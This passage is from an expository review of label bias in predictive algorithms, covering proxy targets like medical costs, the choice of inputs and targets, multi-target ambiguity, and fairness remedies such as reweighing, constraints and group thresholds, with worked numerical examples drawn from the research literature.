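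They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The short model selected more of these high-need patients at every programme size they examined, and it also selected more Black patients. The researchers had removed both race and past spending from its inputs. As the earlier example of ten candidates showed, removing race alone does not help while past spending remains an input.

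The result shows that a hospital with no choice of label could reach more patients with recorded illnesses by using less of its data. The researchers dropped all 22 extra inputs at once, so the result does not show which of them made the longer model worse. The test may also favour the short model, because many of that model's inputs and the measure of need both depend on doctors having diagnosed a patient's illnesses.

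### Whether to focus on the target or the inputs

In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues instead advise developers to focus on the target rather than the inputs. They say race and postcode may improve the predictions if the target is right, but an algorithm with a biased proxy as its target "will be biased regardless of the input variables you include".

The first half of this advice is sound. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 American adults. The label, whether a person developed the disease within ten years, was close to the ideal target, but one input, family history, was flawed. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease and more likely not to know, although they had higher cancer rates. A reported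 family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no difference among Black participants.

Zink and colleagues found that a model without race, which has to give family history the same weight for everyone, underestimated Black participants' risk. When they added race and let the weight differ between the groups, the predictions became better calibrated for both. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66% to 74%. But the ranking barely improved. The model ranked someone who developed cancer above someone who did not 61.3% of the time, up from 60.6%.

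The second half of the playbook's advice is too strong. The playbook points out that the algorithm in the 2019 study was biased even though race was not an input, but that algorithm still used past costs. In the second case study, both models had the same label, and using different inputs changed who was selected. The short model may still have been biased, since the researchers did not report whether Black and White patients with equal scores were equally sick. Dropping inputs can therefore reduce the harm from a bad label, but it does not remove the need for a better label.

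The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also recommend collecting the true outcome where possible, and Obermeyer and his co-authors on the cancer study acknowledge that adding race may not help when the label is biased. A developer should first obtain a good label if possible, and can then use many inputs. If only a biased label is available, the developer has to choose the inputs carefully.

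The playbook's advice holds for an outside auditor in either case. The diagnostic graph can reveal bias whatever its source, so, as Brookings argues, regulators do not need to regulate inputs. But the graph does not show developers which inputs to drop.

### Choosing inputs with expert criteria

They cannot learn this from the theorem either, unless they know the true outcome. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose using only the inputs that experts consider relevant. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created a biased label by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same average from women's.

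A common way to give a model written documents is to convert them into text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content. Even without gender as an explicit input, these embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. This matters because, when label error depends only on a person's group, the bias it adds to the model is:

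difference in average label error between the groups × how strongly the inputs reveal the group

Isley and colleagues measured the second factor by making a male and a female version of each application, with different names and pronouns. The factor was 0.91. A value of 1 would mean that the change completely switched the gender the model inferred. If b is 1, the difference in label error is 2 points, so the biased label adds about 1.8 points to the male version's advantage. When b was 2.5, almost no women were admitted under a policy of taking the top 20%.

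*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in other data. In an income dataset whose inputs strongly reveal gender, the researchers relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. In an employment dataset whose inputs reveal ethnicity only weakly, the same kind of relabelling left the ethnic gap at 5 points. Removing the inputs most closely correlated with the group made label bias less harmful. The test favoured this approach, because the researchers had tied the label errors directly to group membership.

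Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that the admissions officers considered important, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. A language model extracted them from each application. These measures revealed gender only weakly, and the resulting model rated the male and female versions almost equally. It also selected the best-qualified and most gender-balanced class at every level of bias. Adding the embeddings back to the measures improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original scores, as the theorem allows.

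Hiding gender in the documents was less effective. Even with names, pronouns and other obvious signs removed, a model could still tell a random man from a random woman 81% of the time.

The admissions data suited the method unusually well. The researchers based their measures on the guide officers had used to award the original scores, so they captured nearly everything that determined the "true" outcome. Few employers have such a guide, and the researchers had to work with the officers repeatedly to develop the measures.

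The method also fails when the bias affects an input that the model needs. In another test, the researchers gave extra points to applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Degree subject was one of the 396 measures, so the model learned to reward those subjects too much. The quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew. Dropping degree subject would have removed the bonus but also lost information that the officers had good reason to use.

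## Who decides on the target when several are reasonable?

The admissions experiment treated the officers' original scores as the truth. But a university that mainly wanted graduates who would go into public service might need a different target. The ideal target depends on the purpose, and people can disagree about the purpose. In a care programme, an insurer may want lower costs, a doctor less illness and a patient less pain. Each purpose calls for a different label, and medical measurements can't determine which purpose is right.

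An organisation's purpose can also conflict with other people's interests. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university could spend $20,000 a year on full tuition for one poor student. It could instead offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect an extra $240,000 from them over four years. If it chooses the second option, the poor student loses the scholarship, even if the predictions are accurate and the target is exactly what the university wants.

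Even people who share a purpose can define it differently. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that lenders have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) describe a company that predicts dropout at American colleges. At some colleges it predicts whether students will enrol the following autumn, and at others whether they will graduate within four years. A student who takes a term off to work may therefore count as a dropout at one college but not at another.

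### How one team arrived at its target

Passi and Barocas studied how a company makes these choices. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017 and followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. It wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

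The team changed its target as it ran into practical problems:

1. The business staff wanted to predict the quality of a lead. Some thought this depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the team planned to predict which dealer would approve each person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
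3. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence approval. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores without people's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads.
4. Different suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team tried to predict whether each person's score was above 500.

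This did not work either. Many people fell between 476 and 525, and the models could barely separate those above the threshold from those below it. Free tax data did not help. The team decided against buying commercial credit data because it could not check beforehand whether the data would be useful. Two months later, the company halted the project.

Changing the target would also have changed who benefited. If CarCorp had predicted dealers' decisions, it could have sent most people to the dealer most likely to approve them, but the predictions would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. With the 500 threshold, people below it might never have reached a dealer, even if some would have approved them, but dealers might have considered people above it whom they would previously have turned down. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which target is fairer, and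 the staff never explicitly debated the question.

This was a single project, although Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in others at the company. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report similar findings from interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, recruited through their own professional networks. The interviewees considered whether a target captured the intended concept, but also how accurately they could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost and whether it would work elsewhere. They were often flexible about the concept but strict about accuracy. One continued with a project only if the model ranked a person with the outcome above a person without it at least 70% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to be strict about accuracy because they can reduce it to a single number.

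### Tools for comparing candidate targets

If accuracy gets more attention because it is a number, putting a number on relevance too might help. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* with 48 science and technology students who had studied machine learning.

The students used a survey on how the Covid pandemic affected college students. They had to choose one target for a model to identify students who had suffered academically and another for a model to identify those whose mental health had suffered. For each task, they could use any of ten yes-or-no variables as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates. The software quickly trained a model on any candidate and displayed the model's true positive rate. Each student used two of the software's four versions, and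 24 students used each version.

| Version | Candidates at the top of the list | Relevance score shown |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | None | No |
| Performance first | Those with the highest true positive rate | No |
| Relevance first | Those most relevant to the goal | Yes |
| Both | Those that no other candidate beats on both measures | Yes |

To calculate the relevance score, a language model compared the wording of each candidate with the wording of the goal.

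Students who saw only the models' performance chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant, by more than one standard deviation. Students without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and then move to ones that gave better results. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". The students seem not to have noticed it, because they typically rated their final choice as moderately relevant whichever version they had used. Students who saw both measures took 286 seconds on average, compared with 402 for those without recommendations, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

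The researchers judged the students' choices by the same relevance score that some students had seen, which could have exaggerated the benefit of showing it. But they found the same pattern when they calculated relevance from the students' own comparisons of the candidates. Professionals might resist performance bias better than students because they know more about what a model is for.

The tool would be less useful against label choice bias. "Medical costs" and "medical need" are similar phrases, so a score that compares wording could rate cost as a highly relevant target. The score could not reveal a racial gap in spending. The researchers also told the students the goal, so the experiment did not test what happens when people disagree about it.

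### How many people gain or lose a place

Watson-Daniels and colleagues developed a way to measure how much the choice of target matters to individuals. They suppose that an organisation has a fixed number of places and several reasonable targets, and that it combines its predictions of them into one score:

score = w₁ × prediction 1 + w₂ × prediction 2 + …

The organisation puts the predictions on a common scale before weighting them. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so using one target alone means giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. *Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of people who get a place with some weights but not with others.

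Suppose a programme has two places and four patients.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| Q | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Patient P always gets a place and S never does. Q gets the other place if cost is the target, but R gets it if the weight on illness is above about 0.47. The ambiguity is 50%, because the weights change the decision for two of the four patients.

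An organisation can also combine the outcomes instead of the predictions. It would add up each past patient's costs and illnesses, using the chosen weights, and train one model on the total. With ordinary linear regression, the two methods give identical scores, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes and the order of averaging doesn't matter. With other kinds of model, the scores can differ. If a hospital combines predictions, it can still use its cost model for budgeting.

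Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that combines predictions to decide which homeless people should get priority for housing. The tool adds up a person's chances of a hospital stay for mental illness, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits within a year. Adding them up is also a choice of weights, because it counts a given chance of going to jail as much as the same chance of a hospital stay.

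Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied their measure to the synthetic patient records from the 2019 health-care study, using its three labels as the candidate targets. Nearly 5% of patients could gain or lose a place depending on how the targets were weighted. If a programme had places for only 3% of its patients, more people would be affected than there were places. The researchers also kept each target fixed and switched between models that predicted it almost equally well. Switching models could change the decision for slightly over 2% of patients when the target was total costs and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 5% because, by the paper's definitions, they are shares of the patients originally selected, while the 5% is a share of all patients.

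When the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have been selected under any weights. A hospital can justify these selections more easily, because it would have made the same decision with any of the three targets.

Among the top 3% of patients, the Black share differed by more than 10 percentage points between targets, while the share of each outcome captured differed by less than 5. But a gain of less than 5 points can still be proportionally large, as it was for chronic conditions in the original 2019 experiment.

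### Choosing a target for its effect on a group

Watson-Daniels and colleagues then searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. The resulting weights were 0.95 for chronic conditions, 0.05 for total costs and zero for avoidable costs. A hospital could defend this score because it ranks patients almost entirely by predicted illness. But because the search optimized for racial mix, it might have found weights that had little to do with need.

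The researchers illustrated the danger in another test, using two artificial outcomes related to age and a protected group of mostly middle-aged patients. In some versions, one outcome favoured young patients and the other favoured old ones, so a model predicting either outcome selected few of the group's members. Averaging the two predictions favoured middle-aged patients and raised the group's share of places. This happened only because of the group's ages, and the test did not measure whether its members needed the places more.

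The same software can find the weights that select the fewest people from a group. An employer who wanted to exclude Black applicants could try several reasonable-sounding targets and keep the one that excluded the most of them. Passi and Barocas note that choosing a target for this reason would be intentional discrimination, which might be hard to prove because the target would look neutral.

Organisations cannot avoid this danger by refusing to compare targets. A hospital that predicts costs has already chosen a racial mix, even if nobody has calculated it. Comparing the effects on different groups can also prevent unnecessary exclusions. If two targets serve an employer's purpose equally well, the employer can choose the one that excludes fewer women without harming the business.

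The comparison is easiest to defend when it covers only targets that suit the purpose. An organisation could write down its purpose and a list of acceptable targets before it looks at any group's share. It could then publish the results for every target on the list and explain its choice. A hospital that chose illness as its target could say that the programme exists to help sick people, and outsiders could check its claim against blood tests. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that if most places could go to different people under different weights, the organisation may need to deliberate further or reconsider using a model at all.

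### Whether any target is legitimate

Wang and colleagues go further and object to the whole practice of predicting people's futures with machine learning and then making decisions about them based on the predictions, which they call *predictive optimization*. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight important systems to examine, including COMPAS and Optum's algorithm. In the 2023 draft, they conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers can justify them. In the abstract of the journal version (Wang, Kapoor et al., 2024), they argue instead that the practice fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

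Part of their argument is that a label usually differs from what people care about, and that a single variable can't capture several purposes. Once developers have chosen a target, they let accuracy determine the rest of the decision rule, which leaves little room for public debate about what the rule should achieve. A government agency that buys such a system may hand this choice to a private company without realising it. The argument implies that for some decisions, no available target would be legitimate.

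Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of whether each applicant will have an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. A better label would fix the problem with the proxy, but teenagers would still not know when they could expect to drive or why the state had refused them, and families would still have an incentive to move to neighbourhoods with lower predicted risk.

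A real proposal for allocating kidneys met similar resistance. It would have favoured patients likely to gain the most years of life from a transplant, which is a measure of benefit and a plausible ideal target. It was rejected partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which could have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys. Another reason was that the predictions put patients' survival times in the wrong order about a third of the time.

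The evidence for a general presumption against these systems is weaker than the argument about particular cases. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their serious consequences, so the systems may not be typical. They checked each one against seven objections and found only partial or circumstantial evidence in 34 of the 56 checks, which they attribute partly to developers' secrecy. They also argue that technical changes cannot remove these flaws. Such changes cannot make the target match the purpose completely, but a combined label removed most of the measured bias in Optum's algorithm.

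Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives have faults too, since human judgement can be biased and inconsistent, and organised interest groups can influence simple eligibility rules. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. They also set a higher standard for decisions that impose a burden, have severe consequences or leave people no other decision-maker to turn to. Jailing defendants before trial meets all three conditions, and courts have no record of who really offends, so the objection is very strong there and much weaker for a programme that offers extra nursing care.

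Wang and colleagues suggest using broad categories instead of individual risk scores, as American states did when Covid vaccines were scarce. Health workers were among the first to get the vaccine, partly because of their risk and partly in recognition of their work. People could understand and argue about these rules more easily than they could have with individual scores. But officials still had to decide what the vaccines were meant to achieve, and they gave priority to older people because age strongly predicted the risk of death.

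Another option is to help whole schools or neighbourhoods instead of selecting individuals. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), Shirali and colleagues found in a simple mathematical model that selecting individuals works better only when inequality between such units is low and the budget is high. A government that helps whole schools no longer needs a score for each child, but it must still decide whether to choose the schools by poverty, test results or something else.

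## When can reweighting or fairness constraints correct for a flawed target?

If an organisation has no better label, or cannot agree on one, its engineers can keep the flawed label and try to correct for its effect on each group. They can give some training examples more weight, impose a fairness constraint while the model trains, or set a different threshold for each group afterwards. These methods add no information about the true outcome, so they work only if the engineers are right about how the label is wrong.

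### Reweighing the training data

In 2012, Kamiran and Calders described a method they call reweighing. Each training example gets a weight that depends on the person's group and label:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) ÷ share of people with both

The part in brackets is the share of people who would belong to the group and have the label if the two were unrelated. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on 100 past applicants, 50 men and 50 women. It hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women.

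| Applicants | Actual number | Number if hiring were unrelated to sex | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Women hired | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

The hiring rate in the weighted data is 40% for both sexes. Training then goes ahead as usual, except that a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as a mistake about a hired man.

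Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which changes some of the labels, whereas reweighting leaves the records unchanged. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that the law may prohibit changing labels as training on falsified data.

Reweighing equalises the labels across groups in the training data, but the model's selection rates can still differ if the groups differ in other inputs, such as experience. The documentation for Holistic AI's software library therefore overstates the method's effect by saying it makes a model "free from discrimination". Equal selection rates may also be the wrong aim.

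### Constraints during training and thresholds afterwards

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. A fairness constraint limits the search to models that treat the groups equally in some specified way. Engineers often turn the constraint into a penalty, so that the computer minimises a total such as:

prediction error + strength × (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

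*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) used a penalty of this kind to push a model towards demographic parity. At a strength of zero the penalty has no effect, and higher values bring the groups' average scores closer together. The penalty uses average scores because selection is a yes-or-no decision that changes in jumps, which common training methods handle badly. However, equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates, and Jiang and Nachum note that such approximations can make training unstable.

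The third method adjusts a trained model's decisions without retraining it. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced it in 2016, along with two criteria it can satisfy, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 60, including 80% of the people in group A who would repay but only 65% of those in group B. The lender could satisfy equal opportunity by lowering the threshold for group B until it approves 80% of those who would repay in that group too. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) use the fact that the most accurate rule under such a constraint sets a separate threshold for each group on the chance of a good outcome.

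A lender that sets a separate threshold for each group has to know each applicant's group when it decides. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (*Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, 2018) point out that an organisation may want to avoid this because it can amount to "disparate treatment", or treating people differently because of their group.

Separate thresholds also leave the order of people within each group unchanged. If medical costs understate the needs of uninsured people of every race, setting a separate threshold for each race will not move an uninsured patient ahead of an insured patient of the same race. Similarly, *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) argues that rebalancing the groups in the 2019 health-care case is not enough, because the correction has to reach the right patients.

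### Error rates measured on the wrong outcome

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare error rates, which engineers normally calculate from the recorded label. If that label is biased, a model can satisfy either criterion perfectly and still be unfair.

The earlier example of ten candidates for a support programme shows how. Each group has five people, one each with 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 illnesses. Spending is $1,000 per illness in group A and $750 in group B. Suppose the programme is for people with at least 7 illnesses, but the label is whether someone spends at least $6,000. The table compares the two ways of filling the six places.

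| Measure | Places given by predicted spending | Places given by predicted illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate for high spending | 100% in A, 100% in B | 75% in A, 100% in B |
| False positive rate for high spending | 0% in A, 0% in B | 0% in A, 33% in B |
| True positive rate for high need | 100% in A, 67% in B | 100% in A, 100% in B |
| False positive rate for high need | 50% in A, 0% in B | 0% in A, 0% in B |

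When equalized odds is measured against the label, the selection by spending satisfies it and the selection by illness appears biased against group A. An engineer who enforced equalized odds would therefore choose the selection by spending, which misses a third of the high-need people in group B.

Sharma and Deshpande show how label errors enter the true positive rate. Let f be the share of a group's recorded positives that are false. If the errors are random among people with the same true outcome, then:

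recorded true positive rate = (1 − f) × true positive rate + f × false positive rate

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. If 10% of the cases recorded as positive in group B are actually negative, the true positive rate measured from those records is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If all of group A's recorded positives are correct, its measured rate is 80%, so a fair model appears to have a gap of 6 percentage points.

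When f is zero, the recorded rate equals the true rate no matter how many real cases the records miss. Equal opportunity can therefore still hold when the errors go in only one direction, as long as they are random.

### Demographic parity in the health-care case

Demographic parity does not use the outcome, so it avoids these errors. In the example of ten candidates, it would give each group three places. These would go to the right people, those with 7, 8 and 9 illnesses in each group, because the groups are equally ill and spending ranks people correctly within each one.

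But suppose the people in group B have 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 illnesses. Their spending then ranges from $5,250 to $8,250, and the six highest spenders are three people from each group. Selecting by spending now satisfies demographic parity, although it admits someone in A with 7 illnesses and refuses someone in B with 8.

The real algorithm was in a similar position. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Since 3% of all patients were above the cut-off, about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were above it. A check for demographic parity would have suggested a bias against White patients. Enforcing parity would have cut the Black share to 11.9% and taken 58 of every 1,000 places from Black patients, about a third of the places they had. In the retraining experiment, by contrast, changing the label from total costs to chronic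 conditions raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Calibration would not have helped much either. The scores were already close to calibrated for cost, so exact calibration would have raised Black patients' scores only slightly.

Reweighing could have made the bias worse. If 14.1% of high-cost patients were Black, as in the group the researchers' cost model selected, each Black high-cost patient would get a weight of 11.9 ÷ 14.1, or 0.84. The model would then tend to give Black patients lower scores. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies other cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

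An engineer can also choose selection rates that differ between groups. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' method, the engineer states what share of each group should have a positive label. Suppose 20% of group B have a positive label but the engineer believes 40% should. Then half of the people who should have a positive label must have a negative one, so training penalises the model less for disagreeing with negative labels in that group.

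The right rate for each group has to come from outside the data, as Kehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge. When they want equal rates, they recommend the average of the groups' recorded rates because a model can reach it more easily than either group's own rate. That reason has nothing to do with who is ill. A hospital could do better by estimating each group's rate of illness from blood tests on a random sample, but it would still rank patients within each group by the flawed label.

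### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an equal opportunity constraint can sometimes undo the effect of biased records completely. They consider a group A with correct records and a disadvantaged group B with flawed ones, and make three main assumptions:

- The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group. It is wrong about a share η of people in each, and these mistakes are spread evenly.
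- The data may leave out some people in group B, at one rate for those with good outcomes and another for those with bad outcomes.
- The records then show a random share ν of B's remaining good outcomes as bad. They never show a bad outcome as good.

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 workers, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and wants to predict who will do good work. The best rule would accept half of each group and be wrong about 10% of people. The records include everyone, but managers have rated 60% of the good workers in group B as poor.

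| Workers | Really good | Rated good | Rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted by the best rule | 360 | 360 | 40 |
| A, rejected by the best rule | 40 | 40 | 360 |
| B, accepted by the best rule | 90 | 36 | 64 |
| B, rejected by the best rule | 10 | 4 | 96 |

Ordinary training would reject everyone in group B. This disagrees with only 40 of the group's ratings, while the best rule disagrees with 68.

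An equal opportunity constraint changes the result. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it accepts 90% of the workers rated good in each group (360 of 400 and 36 of 40). A model that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in A as well to satisfy the constraint. Its decisions would then mismatch 440 ratings, compared with 148 for the best rule.

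The general proof has three steps:

1. The best rule satisfies the constraint on the flawed records, because random errors remove the same proportion of good ratings from the people it accepts and the people it rejects.
2. Another rule that satisfies the constraint may wrongly reject some people and wrongly accept others. Correcting both kinds of mistake together, while keeping the true positive rate fixed, reduces the disagreements with the records. This continues until the rule is only too strict or only too lenient, by the same amount in both groups.
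3. As such a rule becomes stricter, its disagreements change in a straight line between those of the best rule and those of rejecting everyone. The same is true of leniency and accepting everyone. The best rule therefore wins if it beats both extremes.

When label error is the only problem, this happens if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

r is group B's share of the population. In the example, the first part is 0.64 and the second is −0.056, so group A's reliable records easily outweigh group B's misleading ones. If B is no more than a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the condition holds as long as some good outcomes are labelled correctly. Sharma and Deshpande later proved that the constraint fails to recover the best rule whenever Blum and Stangl's conditions do not hold. They also extended the guarantee to cases where η varies between people within a limit.

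Equalized odds would fail in the example because the best rule's recorded false positive rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Demographic parity would succeed because the best rule accepts half of each group. Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for all the kinds of bias they study, but the example meets Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for demographic parity.

### How the guarantee can fail

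The assumption that the best rule accepts the same share of each group is essential. If the best rule accepted 50% of group A but 20% of group B, its true positive rates would be 90% and 69%, even with perfect records, so an equal opportunity constraint would rule it out. The assumption is a problem in the health-care case, where Black patients were sicker on average.

The label errors must also be random among the people with good outcomes. Suppose the 90 good workers in B that the best rule accepts include all 60 whom managers wrongly rated as poor. The rule would then accept only 30 of the 40 workers in B who were rated good. That is 75%, compared with 90% in A, so the rule would again violate the constraint.

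Blum and Stangl point out that groups commit some crimes at similar rates but are arrested for them at very different rates. Drug crime may be an example, but police do not miss drug offenders at random, because people in lightly policed areas are more likely to escape arrest.

### Weights that undo an assumed bias

Jiang and Nachum instead start from an assumption about how the bias arose and derive weights that reverse it. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. These assumptions could describe managers who try to rate people accurately but have unconscious prejudices. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

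For demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same number, m, for everyone in a group:

recorded odds = m × true odds

Odds are the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one. If m is 1/4, someone with a true chance of 50% (odds of 1) has a recorded chance of 20% (odds of 1/4). The core of the proof is that giving the group's positive examples four times the weight of its negative ones cancels this factor and restores the true odds in the weighted records. The weights also make some kinds of people count more in training overall, but Jiang and Nachum show that a sufficiently flexible model with enough data will still learn the true labels.

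Nobody knows m in advance, so their algorithm searches for it. It trains a model with equal weights, compares the groups' selection rates, and raises the weight of positive examples in any group the model selects too rarely. It then retrains the model and repeats until the rates match. If equal selection is wrong, the weights will be wrong too. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the researchers changed 20% of the training labels to "2". The weights raised accuracy from 88% to 96%, but the researchers had given the algorithm the correct share of 2s.

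Favier and colleagues show that selection bias produces the same pattern as Jiang and Nachum's formula. If three-quarters of a group's positive examples are missing from the data at random, the odds of a positive label fall to a quarter of their true value for everyone in that group. Random label errors, by contrast, reduce the probability of a positive label by a fixed proportion, which a single weight cannot fully reverse. The table shows both cases, with a weight of 4 on positive examples.

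| True chance | Recorded chance if 75% of positives are missing | After weighting | Recorded chance if 60% of positives are mislabelled | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 90% | 36% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% | 14% |

Kamiran and Calders's weights also multiply the odds by a fixed number, so Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing assumes selection bias. In their simulations, however, reweighing corrected selection bias less well than they expected, and they offered only a tentative explanation.

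Weighting can still help with mislabelled data when the decision depends only on whether someone's chance is above 50%. Blum and Stangl prove that it recovers the best rule for such decisions if label errors are the only bias. But if an organisation ranks everyone for a few places, a person in the mislabelled group with a true chance of 90% would still be scored at 69%, and could lose a place to someone in another group with a 75% chance.

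Reweighting can also fail when two biases cancel out in a group's rate of good ratings, as in an example from Blum and Stangl. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in group B would do good work, the same 25% as in group A. The data leave out 200 of the other 300, and managers rate 50 of the 100 good workers as poor. Of the 200 people left in the data, 50 have good ratings, which is still 25%, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But if managers misrated slightly more than half of group B's good workers, the model would reject them all. An equal opportunity constraint would still recover the best rule.

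### Accuracy against the true label

Researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off, because a constraint can only worsen a model's fit to its training labels. But if those labels are biased, a model that fits them less closely may predict the true outcome more accurately.

Wick and colleagues tested fairness constraints on simulated people whose true outcomes did not depend on their group. They added bias to the labels and trained models on them. The constraints sometimes reduced accuracy measured against the biased labels but increased accuracy measured against the true ones, and this benefit grew with the amount of label bias.

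The researchers then used the COMPAS data on reoffending, treating the recorded outcomes as the truth and adding biased errors to them. When they removed some cases so that the groups had equal rates of reoffending, constraints helped again. When they kept the original, unequal rates, constraints made the predictions worse if the added bias was small and helped only once it was large. A constraint based on a false assumption can therefore still improve predictions if the label is biased enough.

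A constraint can also overcorrect if the training data don't represent the population. Suppose the best rule accepts 100 of the 200 people in a group, but half of those 100 are missing from the data. The rule then accepts 50 of the remaining 150, or a third. To raise this to a half, the model must also accept 25 of the other 100 people, so it would accept 125 of the 200 in the full population.

Wick and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection when they made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. They avoided it by calculating the penalty on a separate, representative sample of unlabeled people. An employer could do the same with its current applicants, because selection rates do not depend on how well anyone later performs.

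### Checking the assumptions against the records

Records can sometimes rule out an assumption about bias. If managers mislabel a random third of a group's good outcomes as bad, nobody in that group can have more than a two-thirds chance of a good label, however well qualified they are. Favier and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to test whether a dataset could have come from equal groups with random label errors.

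In one of their invented datasets, 45 of 63 men have a favourable label, including every man with a doctorate and no man with only a bachelor's degree. If these proportions are exact, the men's labels contain no random errors, so the men's true rate is 71%. Among the women, 10 of 37 have a favourable label, including 6 of the 9 with doctorates. At most a third of the women's favourable labels can have been lost, so their true rate is at most 41%. Enforcing demographic parity would therefore mean assuming that the groups have equal true rates when the data show that they cannot.

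The same data also fit the assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally deserving but a third of the deserving women are mislabeled. If so, removing sex from the model's inputs could be a reasonable remedy, because the model would then score people by degree alone. Real records rarely contain many people with identical inputs, so an analyst would have to estimate these proportions, and several assumptions that call for different remedies might fit equally well.

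## What do direct comparisons of the remedies show?

Several assumptions about label bias can fit the same records, so the remedies are easiest to compare where the true outcome is known. Tax audits are one such case, because a thorough audit shows what a person should have paid. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested a new target and several fairness constraints on the same records from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

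### Whether people underpay, and by how much

The IRS audits about 1% or fewer of individual tax returns each year. Since the 1970s it has chosen which returns to audit partly with models that predict who has misreported their tax. In 2014 it audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than any other income group except those earning nearly $1 million. But people with higher incomes were more likely to underreport their tax, and the average amount underreported was largest in the top tenth of incomes.

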